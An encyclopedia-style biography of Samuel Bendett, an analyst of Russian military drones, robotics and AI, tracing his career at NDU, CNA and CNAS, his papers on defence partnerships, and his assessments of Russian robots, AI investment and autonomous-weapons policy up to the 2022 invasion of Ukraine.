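# Samuel Bendett, analyst of Russian military technology at CNA and CNAS

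## Education and posts

Samuel Bendett is an American analyst who studies how Russia's armed forces build and use drones, military robots and artificial intelligence. His main job is as an adviser at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works largely for the US military. He also holds a part-time outside position as an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Newspapers and magazines covering the war in Ukraine often quote him on Russian drones.

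A drone, also called a UAV or UAS, is an aircraft with no crew on board, flown by software or by a person at a distance. A ground robot, or UGV, is a land vehicle with no crew on board. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or finding a target, without a person directing each step. It comes in degrees, so a drone may hold its own course while a person decides what it hits. Bendett's published work is mostly open-source analysis, which draws on public material such as official statements, press reports, arms exhibitions and social media. Much of that material appears only in Russian, a language in which he has native fluency, according to CNA's biography *Samuel Bendett*.

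Nearly all the public information about Bendett's education and career comes from short biographies published by his employers and the hosts of his talks. These biographies share whole sentences, so when two agree, they probably amount to one piece of evidence. *Samuel Bendett*, which the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society for aerospace engineers, posted for a defence forum in 2024, matches CNA's current text almost word for word. The main difference is that CNA now writes "Department of War", the name the Trump administration gave the Defense Department in 2025. The biographies also seldom give dates, so dated papers, notices and events are needed to establish the order of his career.

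### Degrees, early jobs and a blog

Bendett has a Bachelor of Arts in politics and English from Brandeis University and a Master of Arts in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs. Two hosts' biographies list only politics for the first degree, apparently for brevity: *Samuel Bendett* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and *Samuel Bendett* from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade association for defence companies. The Fletcher School calls him an alumnus where it posts his articles, including *Aerial Drones in the Ukraine War*, so the master's degree is one of the few details that someone other than an employer or host confirms. None of the biographies gives a year for either degree.

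His first jobs are the least documented part of his career. CNA and the other organisations write that he worked for the US Congress, private companies and non-profits on foreign policy, resolving international conflicts, and defence and security. They do not name the members or committees of Congress, the companies or the non-profits, and they give no dates or job titles, so it is unclear how long he held these jobs.

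Bendett contributed to the blog of RealClearWorld, a website on international affairs, from 2008 to 2016, according to CNAS's *Samuel Bendett*. The oldest of the biographies is *Samuel Bendett* from GovExec, a publisher whose readers are mostly US government officials. It lists his subjects on the blog as Russian military technology, including uncrewed systems; Russian foreign policy; and social and cultural change across the former Soviet Union. For part of that time, his day job at a Pentagon university had little to do with Russia, so the specialism he later became known for seems to have begun as a sideline.

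### National Defense University

Bendett worked at the Center for Technology and National Security Policy, part of the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research arm of the National Defense University (NDU). The centre served Congress and the Pentagon's leadership, and its job was to help officials and their staffs understand new technologies and take account of them in policy. Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, established the institute in 1984 as a focal point for analysis of national security policy and defence strategy, according to the university's journal PRISM. NDU is the Defense Department's university, where senior officers and civilian officials study strategy.

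The earliest dated record of Bendett at NDU is *Public-Private Cooperation in the Department of Defense* (2012), a paper he wrote with Linton Wells II, a former director of the centre. In March 2015 the university published Bendett's *Defense Partnerships* and gave his title as Assistant Research Fellow. Both papers examine the Pentagon's dealings with companies and other outside bodies, and neither is about Russia. The year he joined the university is not public.

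According to GovExec, Bendett researched new technologies that could help the government respond to a crisis. He did this work for the policy branch and the acquisition, technology and logistics branch of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He also helped run field experiments and technology demonstrations for the Defense Department and other agencies, and promoted partnerships with private firms across the department.

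According to GovExec, Bendett also helped the Joint Warfare Analysis Center, a US military organisation, analyse Russian military and security affairs while he was at NDU. His CNA and CNAS biographies omit this work, which is the only specific sign that he worked on Russia for the government before joining CNA.

### CNA

CNA, a private organisation, runs the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research and development centre that does long-term research for the Department of the Navy under a standing contract. Government money therefore pays for most of CNA's work. The arrangement also gives its analysts access to officials and secret material that an academic would rarely have.

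Bendett moved to CNA between March 2015, when NDU still listed him, and January 2017. The later date comes from an older version of CNA's page *Samuel Bendett*, which lists his articles and press quotations from 10 January 2017 to 26 January 2020. He stopped blogging for RealClearWorld in 2016, which is consistent with a change of job that year but does not prove one.

Bendett's first known title at CNA was Associate Research Analyst. It appears in a GovExec biography that dates from December 2017 or later, since it links to an article from that month. The biography describes work that later versions omit. Bendett took part in war games and tabletop exercises sponsored by the Defense Department. In a war game, players make decisions for the different sides in an imagined conflict and see the results; in a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario. He also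 briefed audiences on Russian military capabilities in both classified and open sessions. His subjects at the time included drones, robots, the Russian navy, Russian influence in the former Soviet states, and how Russian leaders make decisions during a military crisis.

Outsiders can check his articles against events, but they cannot know what he told officials in the classified briefings or whether the officials acted on it, so they can only partly judge his influence. CNAS adds that he often presents on Russian drones and AI to the US government, private industry, universities and other think tanks, again without naming particular audiences.

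Bendett rose from associate research analyst to research analyst and then to adviser at CNA, which does not give the dates of these promotions. He was still a research analyst on the page whose list ends in January 2020, and he was an adviser by 2024. A second, undated GovExec biography, also called *Samuel Bendett*, probably dates from between the two, as it already describes him as an adviser with a CNAS fellowship. It also calls him a member of CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence, a role that CNA no longer mentions.

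Bendett's subject has stayed the same, but organisations give different names for his team at CNA. NDIA, introducing him at a meeting of its robotics division in December 2024, called it "Russian Military Analysis" and placed it in CNA's Countering Threats and Challenges Program. CNAS was still using "Russia Studies Program" in August 2026, in *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line*, a notice of a podcast interview. CNA's current biography of him doesn't include a team name. Most likely, CNA renamed or reorganised the group and outside hosts kept copying the old name.

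| Date of the biography | Title at CNA | Unit or team | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 or later | Associate Research Analyst | International Affairs Group, Russia Studies Program | GovExec |
| List of work ends January 2020 | Research Analyst | International Affairs Group, Russia Studies Program | CNA |
| Undated | Adviser | Adversary Analysis Group, Russia Studies Program | GovExec |
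| 2024 | Adviser | Russia Studies | AIAA |
| December 2024 | Adviser | Russian Military Analysis, Countering Threats and Challenges Program | NDIA |
| May 2026 | Adviser | None given | CNA |
| August 2026 | Adviser | Russia Studies Program | CNAS |

### The CNAS fellowship

CNAS is also a non-profit, but it has no single government sponsor. It depends on grants and donations from foundations, governments, individuals and companies, including defence contractors. Bendett belongs to its Technology and National Security Program. In *Technology & National Security*, CNAS describes the programme's purpose as helping American and allied policymakers to compete with China over artificial intelligence, biotechnology, quantum science and other important technologies. Bendett's work on Russian drones is somewhat outside that focus.

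Bendett's CNA job is regular employment, while adjuncts at CNAS commonly earn their living elsewhere. When CNAS (2024) announced three appointments to its defence programme, it described one as a "full-time fellow" and the other two as adjunct senior fellows. Margarita Konaev is a closer parallel to Bendett. She joined his CNAS programme as an adjunct in April 2021 to work on military AI and Russian military innovation, and CNAS (2021) introduced her as a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. As of December 2026, 22 of the 33 people on the programme's roster are adjuncts of some rank, including a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute and the head of global affairs at the AI company Anthropic. The fellowship gives Bendett a second outlet for articles and public events, though the title does not indicate how many hours he spends on it.

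Bendett was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS by 4 June 2020, when CNAS listed him under that title for an online discussion of Russian advances in military automation and AI. CNA's older page on him, which has entries up to late January 2020, does not mention the fellowship, so he may have started it in the first half of that year. This is weak evidence, because organisations often add new articles to a page without updating the biography.

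### Other affiliations

Before joining CNAS, Bendett became a fellow in Russia studies at the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington. GovExec's oldest biography of him describes his work there in the future tense ("his research will involve"), so the appointment was probably new in about December 2017 or early 2018. The first dated mention of the fellowship is the council's *AFPC Fellow in Russia Studies Samuel Bendett interviewed at the SeaAirSpace2018 conference* (2018), a notice of 9 April. The last is the council's *AFPC Fellow in Russia Studies Samuel Bendett quoted in DefenseWorld.Net* (2019), from 31 October. The later biographies omit the fellowship, so it has presumably ended.

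At CSIS he is a non-resident senior associate with the Europe, Russia, and Eurasia Program, another outside role that appears to be unpaid, though its terms are not defined. NDIA mentioned it in December 2024. The tie may be older, since CSIS lists press articles that quote him from December 2023 and an event on Russia's defence industry in June 2024, though neither shows what title he held. CNA's biography of May 2026 omits CSIS, but CNAS still listed the role in August.

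Bendett is an honorary "mad scientist" of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which trains soldiers and writes the Army's doctrine. The command's Mad Scientist Initiative collects ideas about future warfare from people inside and outside the Army. Bendett was writing for the initiative's blog by June 2018, according to CNA's older page, but it is unclear when he received the title.

He is also a subject matter expert on Russian military autonomy and AI for the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center. The Defense Department sponsors the centre to answer technical questions from the department's researchers and contractors, with help from outside specialists. AIAA listed the role in 2024 and CNA still listed it in May 2026, but neither gives a starting date or an example of a question he answered.

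## Papers on public-private cooperation at the National Defense University

While Bendett was at NDU, Pentagon leaders were urging their staff to work with companies, charities and other outside organisations, but the staff often found they could not. Bendett tried to explain why in two papers, the first written with Linton Wells II in October 2012 and the second alone in March 2015. Both appeared in *Defense Horizons*, the university's series of short policy papers. They are the best evidence of what he did there, since his biographies cover the job in a few lines.

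### TIDES and the rejected agreement

Wells was much more senior than Bendett. According to his speaker biography on InfoconDB, he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1991 to 2007 and was the department's acting chief information officer for nearly two years. At NDU, he directed Bendett's centre and led TIDES (Transformative Innovation for Development and Emergency Support), the project from which the 2012 paper takes its example.

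TIDES looked for quick, affordable and sustainable ways to help people after a war or a disaster, or in extreme poverty. It collected information about available equipment and passed it to officials and field workers. Wells explained in *Program Sets Shape for Future Humanitarian Operations* (Kilbride, 2008), a Defense Department news article, that the project had no mandate to develop, produce or deploy equipment. *Project Aims to Help War-torn Nations*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service, lists the seven needs the project covered: shelter, water, power, cooking, heating and lighting, sanitation, and communications. The team tested possible solutions against four cases, including refugees in Africa and a major disaster in the Washington area.

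The Pentagon paid for this research, which supported its own missions. STAR-TIDES, the wider network around the project, lists four: disaster relief, stabilisation and reconstruction after conflict, help for civil authorities inside the United States, and building partners' capacity.

Experts from companies and universities did much of the technical work, recommending technologies and pursuing the research and development. By 2008 the network had several hundred members, from Iceland to Singapore. TIDES also held a public demonstration every year. For the seventh, in October 2013, the National Defense University expected more than 70 non-profits, citizens' associations and specialised vendors to show their equipment outdoors at Fort McNair in Washington, without water, power or shelter. More than 20 civilian groups and businesses were then to exhibit inside the Pentagon.

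In 2010 a company invited TIDES to join it in producing a trade show about humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. Senior officials had told the Defense Department to pursue such partnerships, but department lawyers told the project's managers to reject the agreement, and the show did not go ahead as a joint venture. Wells and Bendett attribute the trouble largely to the word "partner", because people in the department disagreed about its legal meaning. In ordinary speech a partner is anyone you work with, but when a government agency calls a company its partner, customers may conclude that the government vouches for the company. Federal ethics rules generally bar officials from using their positions to endorse a business, and the lawyers feared that the agreement would look like an endorsement.

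Wells and Bendett considered the refusal a loss because they thought the show would have advanced the government's mission and promoted efficiency. Wells ran the project, so their account comes from the side that lost the argument. The lawyers' worry also has some force, because a jointly produced trade show would have tied TIDES to a single firm, whereas its own demonstrations gave space to dozens of exhibitors at once. Even so, the case shows a gap between general encouragement from senior officials and the approval a manager needs for a particular agreement.

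The gap extended beyond one university project. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military, had asked a panel of outside business advisers to identify the legal and fiscal authorities under which the Defense Department could collaborate with the private sector. The panel approved its recommendations in July 2012, according to the Defense Business Board's *Public Private Collaboration in the Department of Defense* (2012), three months before Wells and Bendett published theirs.

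### The 2012 framework

Wells and Bendett begin by saying that partners should share a purpose, goals and standards. They think cooperation works best when every partner gains something of value and all make comparable concessions. The partners may still want different things, such as publicity for a company and generators for a relief agency, provided that each can get what it wants.

The framework then sorts partnerships by how formal they are. Bendett restated this "continuum of formality" in 2015 as four categories:

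1. The partners have a contract.
2. They work under well-defined standards and protocols.
3. They have only a broad framework for dealing with each other.
4. The relationship is still emerging, and nobody has defined its terms.

The categories form a continuum because cooperation often develops without a plan. After an earthquake, for example, a military unit and a charity might start by exchanging information, then agree on procedures for sharing transport, and sign a contract only if the work continues. The scheme is meant to help officials identify the advantages and drawbacks of each category.

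For a case like TIDES, the scheme's terms are more exact than "partner". A manager could ask a lawyer to approve a contract with stated duties, or a loose arrangement open to any company, and the lawyer would know which was meant. The categories don't settle the question of endorsement, because a contract with one firm may look like favouritism just as an informal tie may. Officials would still need to know what the law permits.

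Wells and Bendett therefore asked the department to clarify its legal authorities and give the subject more attention and adequate resources. They expected small changes to bring some benefit but thought large-scale cooperation would need "systemic solutions". They left a fuller framework, with more examples, to later research.

### Partnerships across the department

By the time Bendett returned to the subject, the department had issued an April 2013 policy memorandum on public-private partnerships, and Congress had authorised the armed services to make service agreements with other levels of government. Because those agreements are between two public bodies, such as a military base and a neighbouring city, Bendett used the broader term P4, which covers both public-private and public-public partnerships.

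For *Defense Partnerships* he reviewed earlier research and existing projects, attended conferences and workshops, and interviewed Defense Department staff, including some at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations in a region or in a field such as transport. Three people from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton helped him prepare the paper. He doesn't say how many interviews he did and seldom indicates how many people shared a view, so the paper is better evidence that certain problems existed than of how common they were.

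Bendett found that interest in partnerships was growing, partly because budgets were tight and offices hoped to "do more with less". Without central instructions, each office was writing its own standards and procedures. The regional commands were also specialising. Northern Command, responsible for North America, built partnerships for disaster relief; Southern Command, for Latin America, used them against drug and human trafficking; and Pacific Command used them to train and educate its partners in the region. The commands occasionally shared experience, as when Northern Command used its relationship with the retailer Walmart to support Pacific Command during Operation Tomodachi, the American relief effort after Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

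Some of his examples show what a partnership could achieve. At the Army's proving ground in Yuma, Arizona, General Motors took a 50-year lease and helped finance, build and maintain a complex for hot-weather testing. The company got a secure site with restricted airspace, and the Army estimated that it saved more than $100 million. Before Hurricane Sandy struck the east coast in 2012, Northern Command had arranged for military transport to carry electricity companies' crews in an emergency. After the storm, Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft carried the companies' staff and supplies from the west coast to the east to repair the grid. Bendett credits this response to the existing agreement and repair plans.

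A preparedness partnership between hospitals in Bethesda, Maryland, was in the most formal category but still struggled with different organisational cultures, incompatible medical records systems, and shortages of money and staff. Bendett also lists conditions that make a partnership unsuitable. For instance, if a private investor cannot expect stable revenue or a long enough term to recover its money, the department should probably find another way to do the job.

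#### Why staff avoided partnerships

In the 2015 paper, Bendett described the legal confusion that had stopped the TIDES agreement as a problem for the whole department. He judged that the necessary laws and policies were mostly in place, but government lawyers disagreed widely about how to apply them, even within a single service. Some officials gave up on partnerships and chose simpler methods that could cost more.

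Interviewees at the combatant commands had particular trouble with the rules on gifts and on seeking partners. Many regulations required an office to "partner with one, partner with all", or officials interpreted them that way. Such a rule addresses the concern about favouritism that the lawyers had raised over the trade show, but an office that accepts every company may attract more partners than it can manage. Staff therefore wanted guidance on how to choose a few partners fairly.

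Budgeting gave staff another reason to avoid partnerships. The department usually estimated a project's cost assuming it would pay the whole bill, and Congress then provided the funds. If a partnership could cut that cost by a quarter, the official who arranged it would have to accept more complexity and risk but probably could not spend the savings on anything else, so paying the full price was easier. This explanation is the most persuasive part of the paper because it explains why staff might avoid partnerships even when they understand the law and their superiors approve.

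Success was also hard to measure. New programmes tended to count partners and quick results, while older ones looked at the return on investment. Some benefits could not be counted. When an Air Force research laboratory worked with Antelope Valley College in California, for example, the college gained students and a better curriculum, and the laboratory gained a larger pool of engineers to hire. There was no common method for comparing such results with a lower electricity bill at a base.

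#### Training, shared lessons and a central office

Bendett thought that defence staff knew their own specialisms but that few had learned how to identify and develop a partnership. Officers at the combatant commands also changed posts often, so a command could lose the person who understood an agreement while it was still running. He suggested making partnerships a subspecialty within military careers and teaching the subject at all levels, including the senior service schools.

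Lessons from past projects were scattered in the same way. People told success stories, but the department had no formal system for recording what had worked. NDU researchers had started to compile a record by listing 124 effective partnerships from around the world, with the brief history, purpose and members of each. Bendett wanted to add the main terms of each agreement, its costs and benefits, and the problems the partners had met. These additions matter because a list of successes alone cannot show which features make a partnership work, since failed partnerships may have had the same ones.

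His main proposal was a central office for partnerships that would standardise paperwork, monitor projects, collect good practice, and offer training and technical advice. He wanted the office to coordinate rather than give orders, so that each command could adapt its partnerships to its own mission. He cited research in which private companies valued having a centre of expertise on the government's side, and pointed to existing centres in Europe and Canada. He also observed that 33 American states had laws enabling infrastructure partnerships but only seven had dedicated units, and took this as a sign that legal permission often goes unused without an organisation to support it.

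The proposed central office could plausibly reduce the confusion over law and stop each project from inventing its own procedures. It would do less about the budget. He wrote that people were discouraged from trying because their offices could not keep any of what they saved, but his closing recommendations do not include letting them keep a share. He also called for changes to how the White House budget office counts the costs and revenues of partnerships, but the department did not control that.

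### His other duties

The papers confirm one of the duties listed in Bendett's biographies, working on partnerships across the Defense Department. They also gave him an early grounding in how states deal with private firms, which he later wrote about in his work on Russian technology.

Evidence for the rest of the job comes mainly from CNA's early biography of him. The 2015 paper partly supports the biography's account of his research for the Pentagon's policy branch, because Bendett drew on a working group convened by the office for special operations and low-intensity conflict, which is part of that branch. This shows that he had dealings with the branch, but not that it commissioned his research. The paper contains no similar evidence of work for the acquisition branch.

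The biography is also the source for his part in field experiments and technology demonstrations, but it does not name the project. TIDES is an obvious candidate because it staged demonstrations at the same university and Bendett wrote about it with its director, though co-writing a paper about TIDES does not mean that he helped to run it.

Neither paper contains evidence that Bendett helped the Joint Warfare Analysis Center with Russian military analysis. The biography describes the center as an Army organisation, but it is a joint one that serves commands across the armed forces, mainly by analysing the networks and infrastructure an adversary depends on. It is not known what Bendett contributed or for how long.

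## Russian robots and military AI before the 2022 invasion

At CNA, Bendett wrote almost entirely about Russia, and for a much wider audience than he had at NDU. From 2017 to 2021 he argued that Russia trailed the United States in most military robotics and artificial intelligence, but that its government had become serious about catching up and might surprise its rivals. He relied mainly on Russian officials, manufacturers and military journals, which are much more informative about what the armed forces want than about whether a machine works in combat.

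### The case for watching Russian robots

In October 2017, Bendett said that Russia was still behind "the Chinese, Iranians, and the Turks" in armed uncrewed systems (Freedberg, *Russian Robots*, 2017). He was more concerned that Russia's bureaucratic arms industry had started to organise itself and was getting large new investment. Russia already led in only one field, electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving the radio and navigation signals that an opponent's weapons depend on.

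Bendett developed the point about organisation that December in *Red Robots Rising* (2017), an essay for the online journal The Strategy Bridge. Until a few years earlier, Russian companies had designed robots with no common plan. In 2014 the Defence Ministry approved a programme for military robotics up to 2025 and formed a commission under the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. The ministry also began an annual robotics conference in 2016. Freedberg pointed out in Breaking Defense (2017) that American officers and manufacturers routinely meet like this, but that such meetings were new for Russia.

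His evidence was strongest on small, unarmed drones. Russian forces had used them in eastern Ukraine to direct artillery, and in Syria they flew drones more often than piloted aircraft. The drones were cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. In the Leer-3 system, Orlan-10 drones carried jammers to disrupt mobile phone networks, something the US military had not done.

Bendett had little information on armed ground robots besides official statements. He repeated a claim that the Nerehta, a mid-sized robot with a machine gun, and other combat robots had outperformed crewed vehicles "in a number of parameters" at a testing ground, but did not say which ones. He was more sceptical about the bureaucracy, writing that several new agencies had overlapping duties and might get in each other's way. He also wrote that the budget would limit what the armed forces could buy.

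A month later Bendett put the case more strongly in *Russia Is Poised To Surprise The US In Battlefield Robotics* (2018), an article for the news site Defense One. He gave two main reasons. Russia's political and military leaders agreed that robots were important, and a very small group could make the final decisions, so projects moved quickly. Russian planners also wanted ground robots that would fight alongside soldiers or ahead of them, while the US Army planned to introduce them slowly and use them mostly for scouting and support. Bendett suggested that the United States might begin its own push for larger armed vehicles.

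The text is more careful than the headline. Bendett wrote that Russia "may be inching ahead" in designing and testing a variety of machines and in thinking about how to use them, but that the Russians were "hardly 'ten feet tall'" and the United States still led in many, if not all, advanced technologies. Still, his argument depends on treating a wide range of prototypes as a sign of a future force. He acknowledged that American officers doubted whether ground robots could survive and keep working on a complex battlefield. Within months, a Russian military researcher gave them good reason for those doubts.

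### The Uran-9

The Uran-9 is a ten-ton ground robot about the size of a small tank. It carries a 30mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank rockets. In December 2017 Bendett described it as a machine for future combat and said the Russian and Western media were presenting its prototype as a sign of things to come. In 2018 a deputy defence minister, Yuri Borisov, confirmed that Russia had tested it in Syria.

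Bendett reported the results in June 2018 in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, for the US Army's Mad Scientist blog. His source was a talk given at a Russian conference that April by Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute. The designers had intended a crew to control the Uran-9 from up to three kilometres away, but among low buildings in Syria the range was only 300 to 500 metres. The crew lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon fired late or failed to fire, and the vehicle had to stop before using it. Parts of the suspension had problems, and the sensors could identify targets no more than two kilometres away.

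Anisimov concluded that uncrewed ground vehicles would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he thought, they were best used against fixed, well-defended positions, in support of other troops and with repair crews nearby. He also doubted that an operator at a safe distance could understand what was happening around the vehicle quickly enough to respond.

Bendett accepted that a first combat trial would expose faults, but noted that the ministry had been testing the Uran-9 for some time. He went back to a ministry video and noticed that the robot fired its machine guns while moving but stopped to fire its cannon. The test range was an open field with a few obstacles, unlike a Syrian town. He wrote that "perhaps many observers bought into the idea" that the vehicle would work as built. In January, he had himself described Russian trials of armed ground robots as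 "rigorous". The correction is valuable because he took it from a Russian specialist and published it in detail, though he added the caution "if true". He concluded that the Uran-9 was still a test bed and its full value would be clear only if it could carry out a mission autonomously.

The ministry was more optimistic. According to *Russian AI-Enabled Combat* (2019), it claimed to have solved the main problems and was supposedly accepting the robot into service as of January 2019, only nine months after Anisimov's talk. Bendett covered the robot again in his chapter on robotics in *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), a report from the London think tank Chatham House. By then the ministry was planning a unit of 20 Uran-9s and intended to spend several years studying their use in combat. Bendett also cited Russian analysts who wanted to restrict such robots to reconnaissance or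 minor conflicts, because heavy artillery would destroy them in a large battle. He thought a clash between Russian and enemy robots was potentially "still many years away".

The chapter states clearly that people remotely controlled practically all of Russia's military robots, whatever officials called them. Its tables are less precise, listing "principal" systems "deployed by the Russian armed forces" that include some concepts, such as a drone swarm whose range was still "to be determined". The entry for the Uran-9 gives a control range of up to four kilometres but omits the much shorter range reported from Syria.

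Kohanets reported in *From Hype to Humiliation* that Russia has not used the Uran-9 in Ukraine. The article drew on the website Defence Blog and was written for a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. The outlet has an interest in mocking Russian weapons, but the report fits Anisimov's assessment, and Bendett's from June 2018, better than it fits the January 2018 warning.

### Money and organisation in AI

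In September 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever mastered artificial intelligence would rule the world. Bendett thought Putin was recognising that Russia was behind, though some observers took the remark as a hint of secret breakthroughs. As evidence, his *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018) cited Russia's annual domestic investment in AI, which was "probably around 700 million rubles ($12.5 million)", while American and Chinese companies were spending billions.

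The estimate supports his general point, but it is rough. Bendett attributed it to public statistics, which he did not name and which would presumably miss secret military projects. He also wrote that private investment was expected to reach 28 billion rubles ($500 million) by 2020. That would be 40 times the estimate for all investment about two years earlier, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

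Other writers used similar figures to mean different things. *Weapons of the weak*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives $12.5 million as the Russian government's yearly spending on AI research. An opinion article in The Hill puts Russia's private spending at under $15 million. A later article posted by the American Foreign Policy Council describes even the 28 billion rubles differently, as money the government had planned to spend. It also describes a newer plan for 2019 to 2021, with about $719 million for research centres, start-ups and products. The estimate is therefore best read as a sign that Russia was spending very little in early 2018, and it soon went out of date.

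In *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI* (2018), Bendett wrote that the leaders of Russia's Defence Ministry had decided that if they couldn't outspend their competitors, "perhaps they can out-organize them". In March 2018 the ministry held a conference on AI with the education ministry and the Russian Academy of Sciences. The Foundation for Advanced Studies, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, proposed common standards in areas such as image recognition and the control of autonomous systems.

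On 27 February 2019, Putin ordered a national AI strategy and allowed less than four months to align the work of government, the military, universities and private companies, Bendett reported in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* (2019). The finished strategy provided 66 billion rubles ($1.02 billion) of federal money, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025).

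Bendett left open whether the government could create the kind of technology industry that Russia lacked. He cited Skolkovo, a state-backed technology centre near Moscow that was meant to be Russia's Silicon Valley. It had the president's support but produced a fraction of what its backers had promised.

Bendett made an exception for electronic warfare, where he expected machine learning to bring the biggest and fastest advances. Russian units in Syria, eastern Ukraine and Crimea were recording the signals of Western aircraft, ships and missiles, and software could learn from these recordings. His argument is plausible because machine learning needs data, and Russia was collecting data that few others had. But he was describing what Russia could do with the recordings and had no results to report.

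### Cooperation with China

In *China, Russia Deepen Technological Ties* (2019), Bendett and Elsa Kania, a specialist on China's military who was also an adjunct at CNAS, argued that outside pressure was limiting both countries' access to foreign markets and technology. They wrote that each country hoped the other could make up for its weaknesses, and advised the United States to follow the joint projects closely so that new developments would not surprise it.

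Their longer study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *A new Sino-Russian high-tech partnership* (2019), identified five forms of cooperation: official dialogues, joint investment funds, technology parks, competitions and academic exchange. The two governments launched one of the funds in September 2019 with an initial budget of $1 billion, to be spent mainly on AI. These are mostly agreements and promises of money, which show that the governments wanted to cooperate but not how much useful technology resulted.

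There is firmer evidence from the Chinese company Huawei, which in 2019 bought facial recognition technology from the Russian start-up Vocord and hired most of its staff. Huawei also paid for laboratories and courses at Russian universities. Russia gained money and training from the exchange, but it could become more dependent on its partner.

In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bendett wrote that it was unclear whether China could replace the Western products that Russia had lost. RFE/RL (2025), a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Chinese and Indian companies hesitated to sell advanced chips to Russia because they feared being sanctioned themselves.

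### CNA's report on AI in Russia

The most thorough of these works is *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021). Bendett is the second of its eight authors, and CNA names him as one of the contacts for it, but the report does not list who wrote which chapter. The team produced it for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then in charge of bringing AI into the US armed forces. They spent a year on the project and published more than 20 newsletters in that time.

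Edmonds and colleagues found that state-owned companies led most Russian work on AI. Some Russians worried that this reliance on federal money discouraged people from taking risks. The country was also short of trained specialists, partly because many had left for better-paid jobs abroad. Military strategists wanted AI mainly to handle information for commanders and to give machines more autonomy, but the armed forces had no clear official definition of autonomy. The Defence Ministry's encyclopedia, for example, defined a "robotic system" without distinguishing armed systems from unarmed ones.

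The team warned that many of the people they quoted may not have understood AI, and they consulted CNA's technical specialists about some of the claims. In a review for a German journal of strategic studies, Hildebrandt called *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021) comprehensive but noted that it relied almost entirely on open Russian sources. He wrote that Russia's leaders generally did not reveal the current state of their systems, so the team had to work with limited information about earlier ones.

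The report cites Bendett's 2018 article on ground robots, and his Chatham House chapter takes its tables from the report, so the report's agreement with either one is not independent confirmation.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons at the United Nations for years. After the talks of November 2017, American military leaders often stressed that Russia did not have the same internal restrictions as the United States. Bendett agreed that Russia's conduct at the UN seemed to support this claim, but he thought its position was "more nuanced" than many in the West knew.

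Bendett thought Russia opposed a ban because it regarded the use of its armed forces as a question of sovereignty. It nevertheless declared the loss of "meaningful human control" over weapons inadmissible. Russian experts worried that a machine might behave unpredictably or that hackers might turn it against its own side. The head of the company that made the Uran robots said that people would make the final decision to fire, to prevent robots from "rebelling" because of programming errors. Bendett thought the Russian debate was moving towards a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a strike before the machine carries it out.

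The Russians Bendett cited worried mostly about losing control of their own weapons. This worry can justify keeping an operator without leading a government to accept international limits. It also weakens as machines become more reliable, which may explain a contradiction Bendett described in 2021. The ministry promised human control but hoped for full autonomy later, presumably once an operator had approved the targets.

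In *Putin Urges AI Limits — But for Thee, Not Me?* (December 2020), he compared Russia's words with its conduct. Nikolai Patrushev, secretary of Russia's Security Council, had called in April 2019 for international rules on AI "as quickly as possible". Putin asked the UN for similar rules in September 2020. Yet Russia maintained it was too early to regulate autonomous weapons because AI could not yet operate them. At home, the prime minister had approved a plan for regulating AI and robotics that prioritized human well-being and prohibited machines from harming people on their own initiative.

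Bendett took the domestic plan seriously enough to question the common view that Russia had no ethical framework for AI. But he wanted to see what the government would do to carry it out, and quoted the Russian proverb "not by word, but by deed". He also asked how an appeal to humanitarian values fitted with Russia's recent conduct in Syria and its attacks on the political opposition. A few months later, the CNA team said more bluntly that it expected Russia to keep opposing any limit on autonomous weapons, or even a definition of them.

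### The invasion as a test

The invasion quickly contradicted some of what Bendett had expected. In *How Russia used Syria as a UAV laboratory*, an interview Defense News released on 28 February 2022, he explained how Russia had turned its Cold War weakness in battlefield awareness into a strength. But within days he was asking why Russian columns were driving into ambushes that reconnaissance drones should have helped them avoid.

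In *Where Are Russia's Drones?* (2022), for Defense One, he considered several explanations for the apparent absence of Russian drones. Ukrainian air defences and jamming might be keeping them away, or they might be in use but too small for people on the ground to see. He noted that the ministry had only recently cleared the purchase of larger and more capable models. Ukraine had reported using defences against drones near Mariupol, so he assumed that Russian units advancing from Crimea had drones. He thought Russia was probably using more drones than people realised.

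Bendett soon changed his emphasis. By 11 March, as Ward reported in *The U.S. can't stop Poland from giving Ukraine its MiGs* (2022), he took the ambushes as a sign that small Russian units had not been using drones for reconnaissance and had in effect ignored their training. He added that drones had started to appear over the past several days. His earlier work had described the drones and the units meant to operate them, but this did not show whether commanders would use them properly in a hurried invasion.

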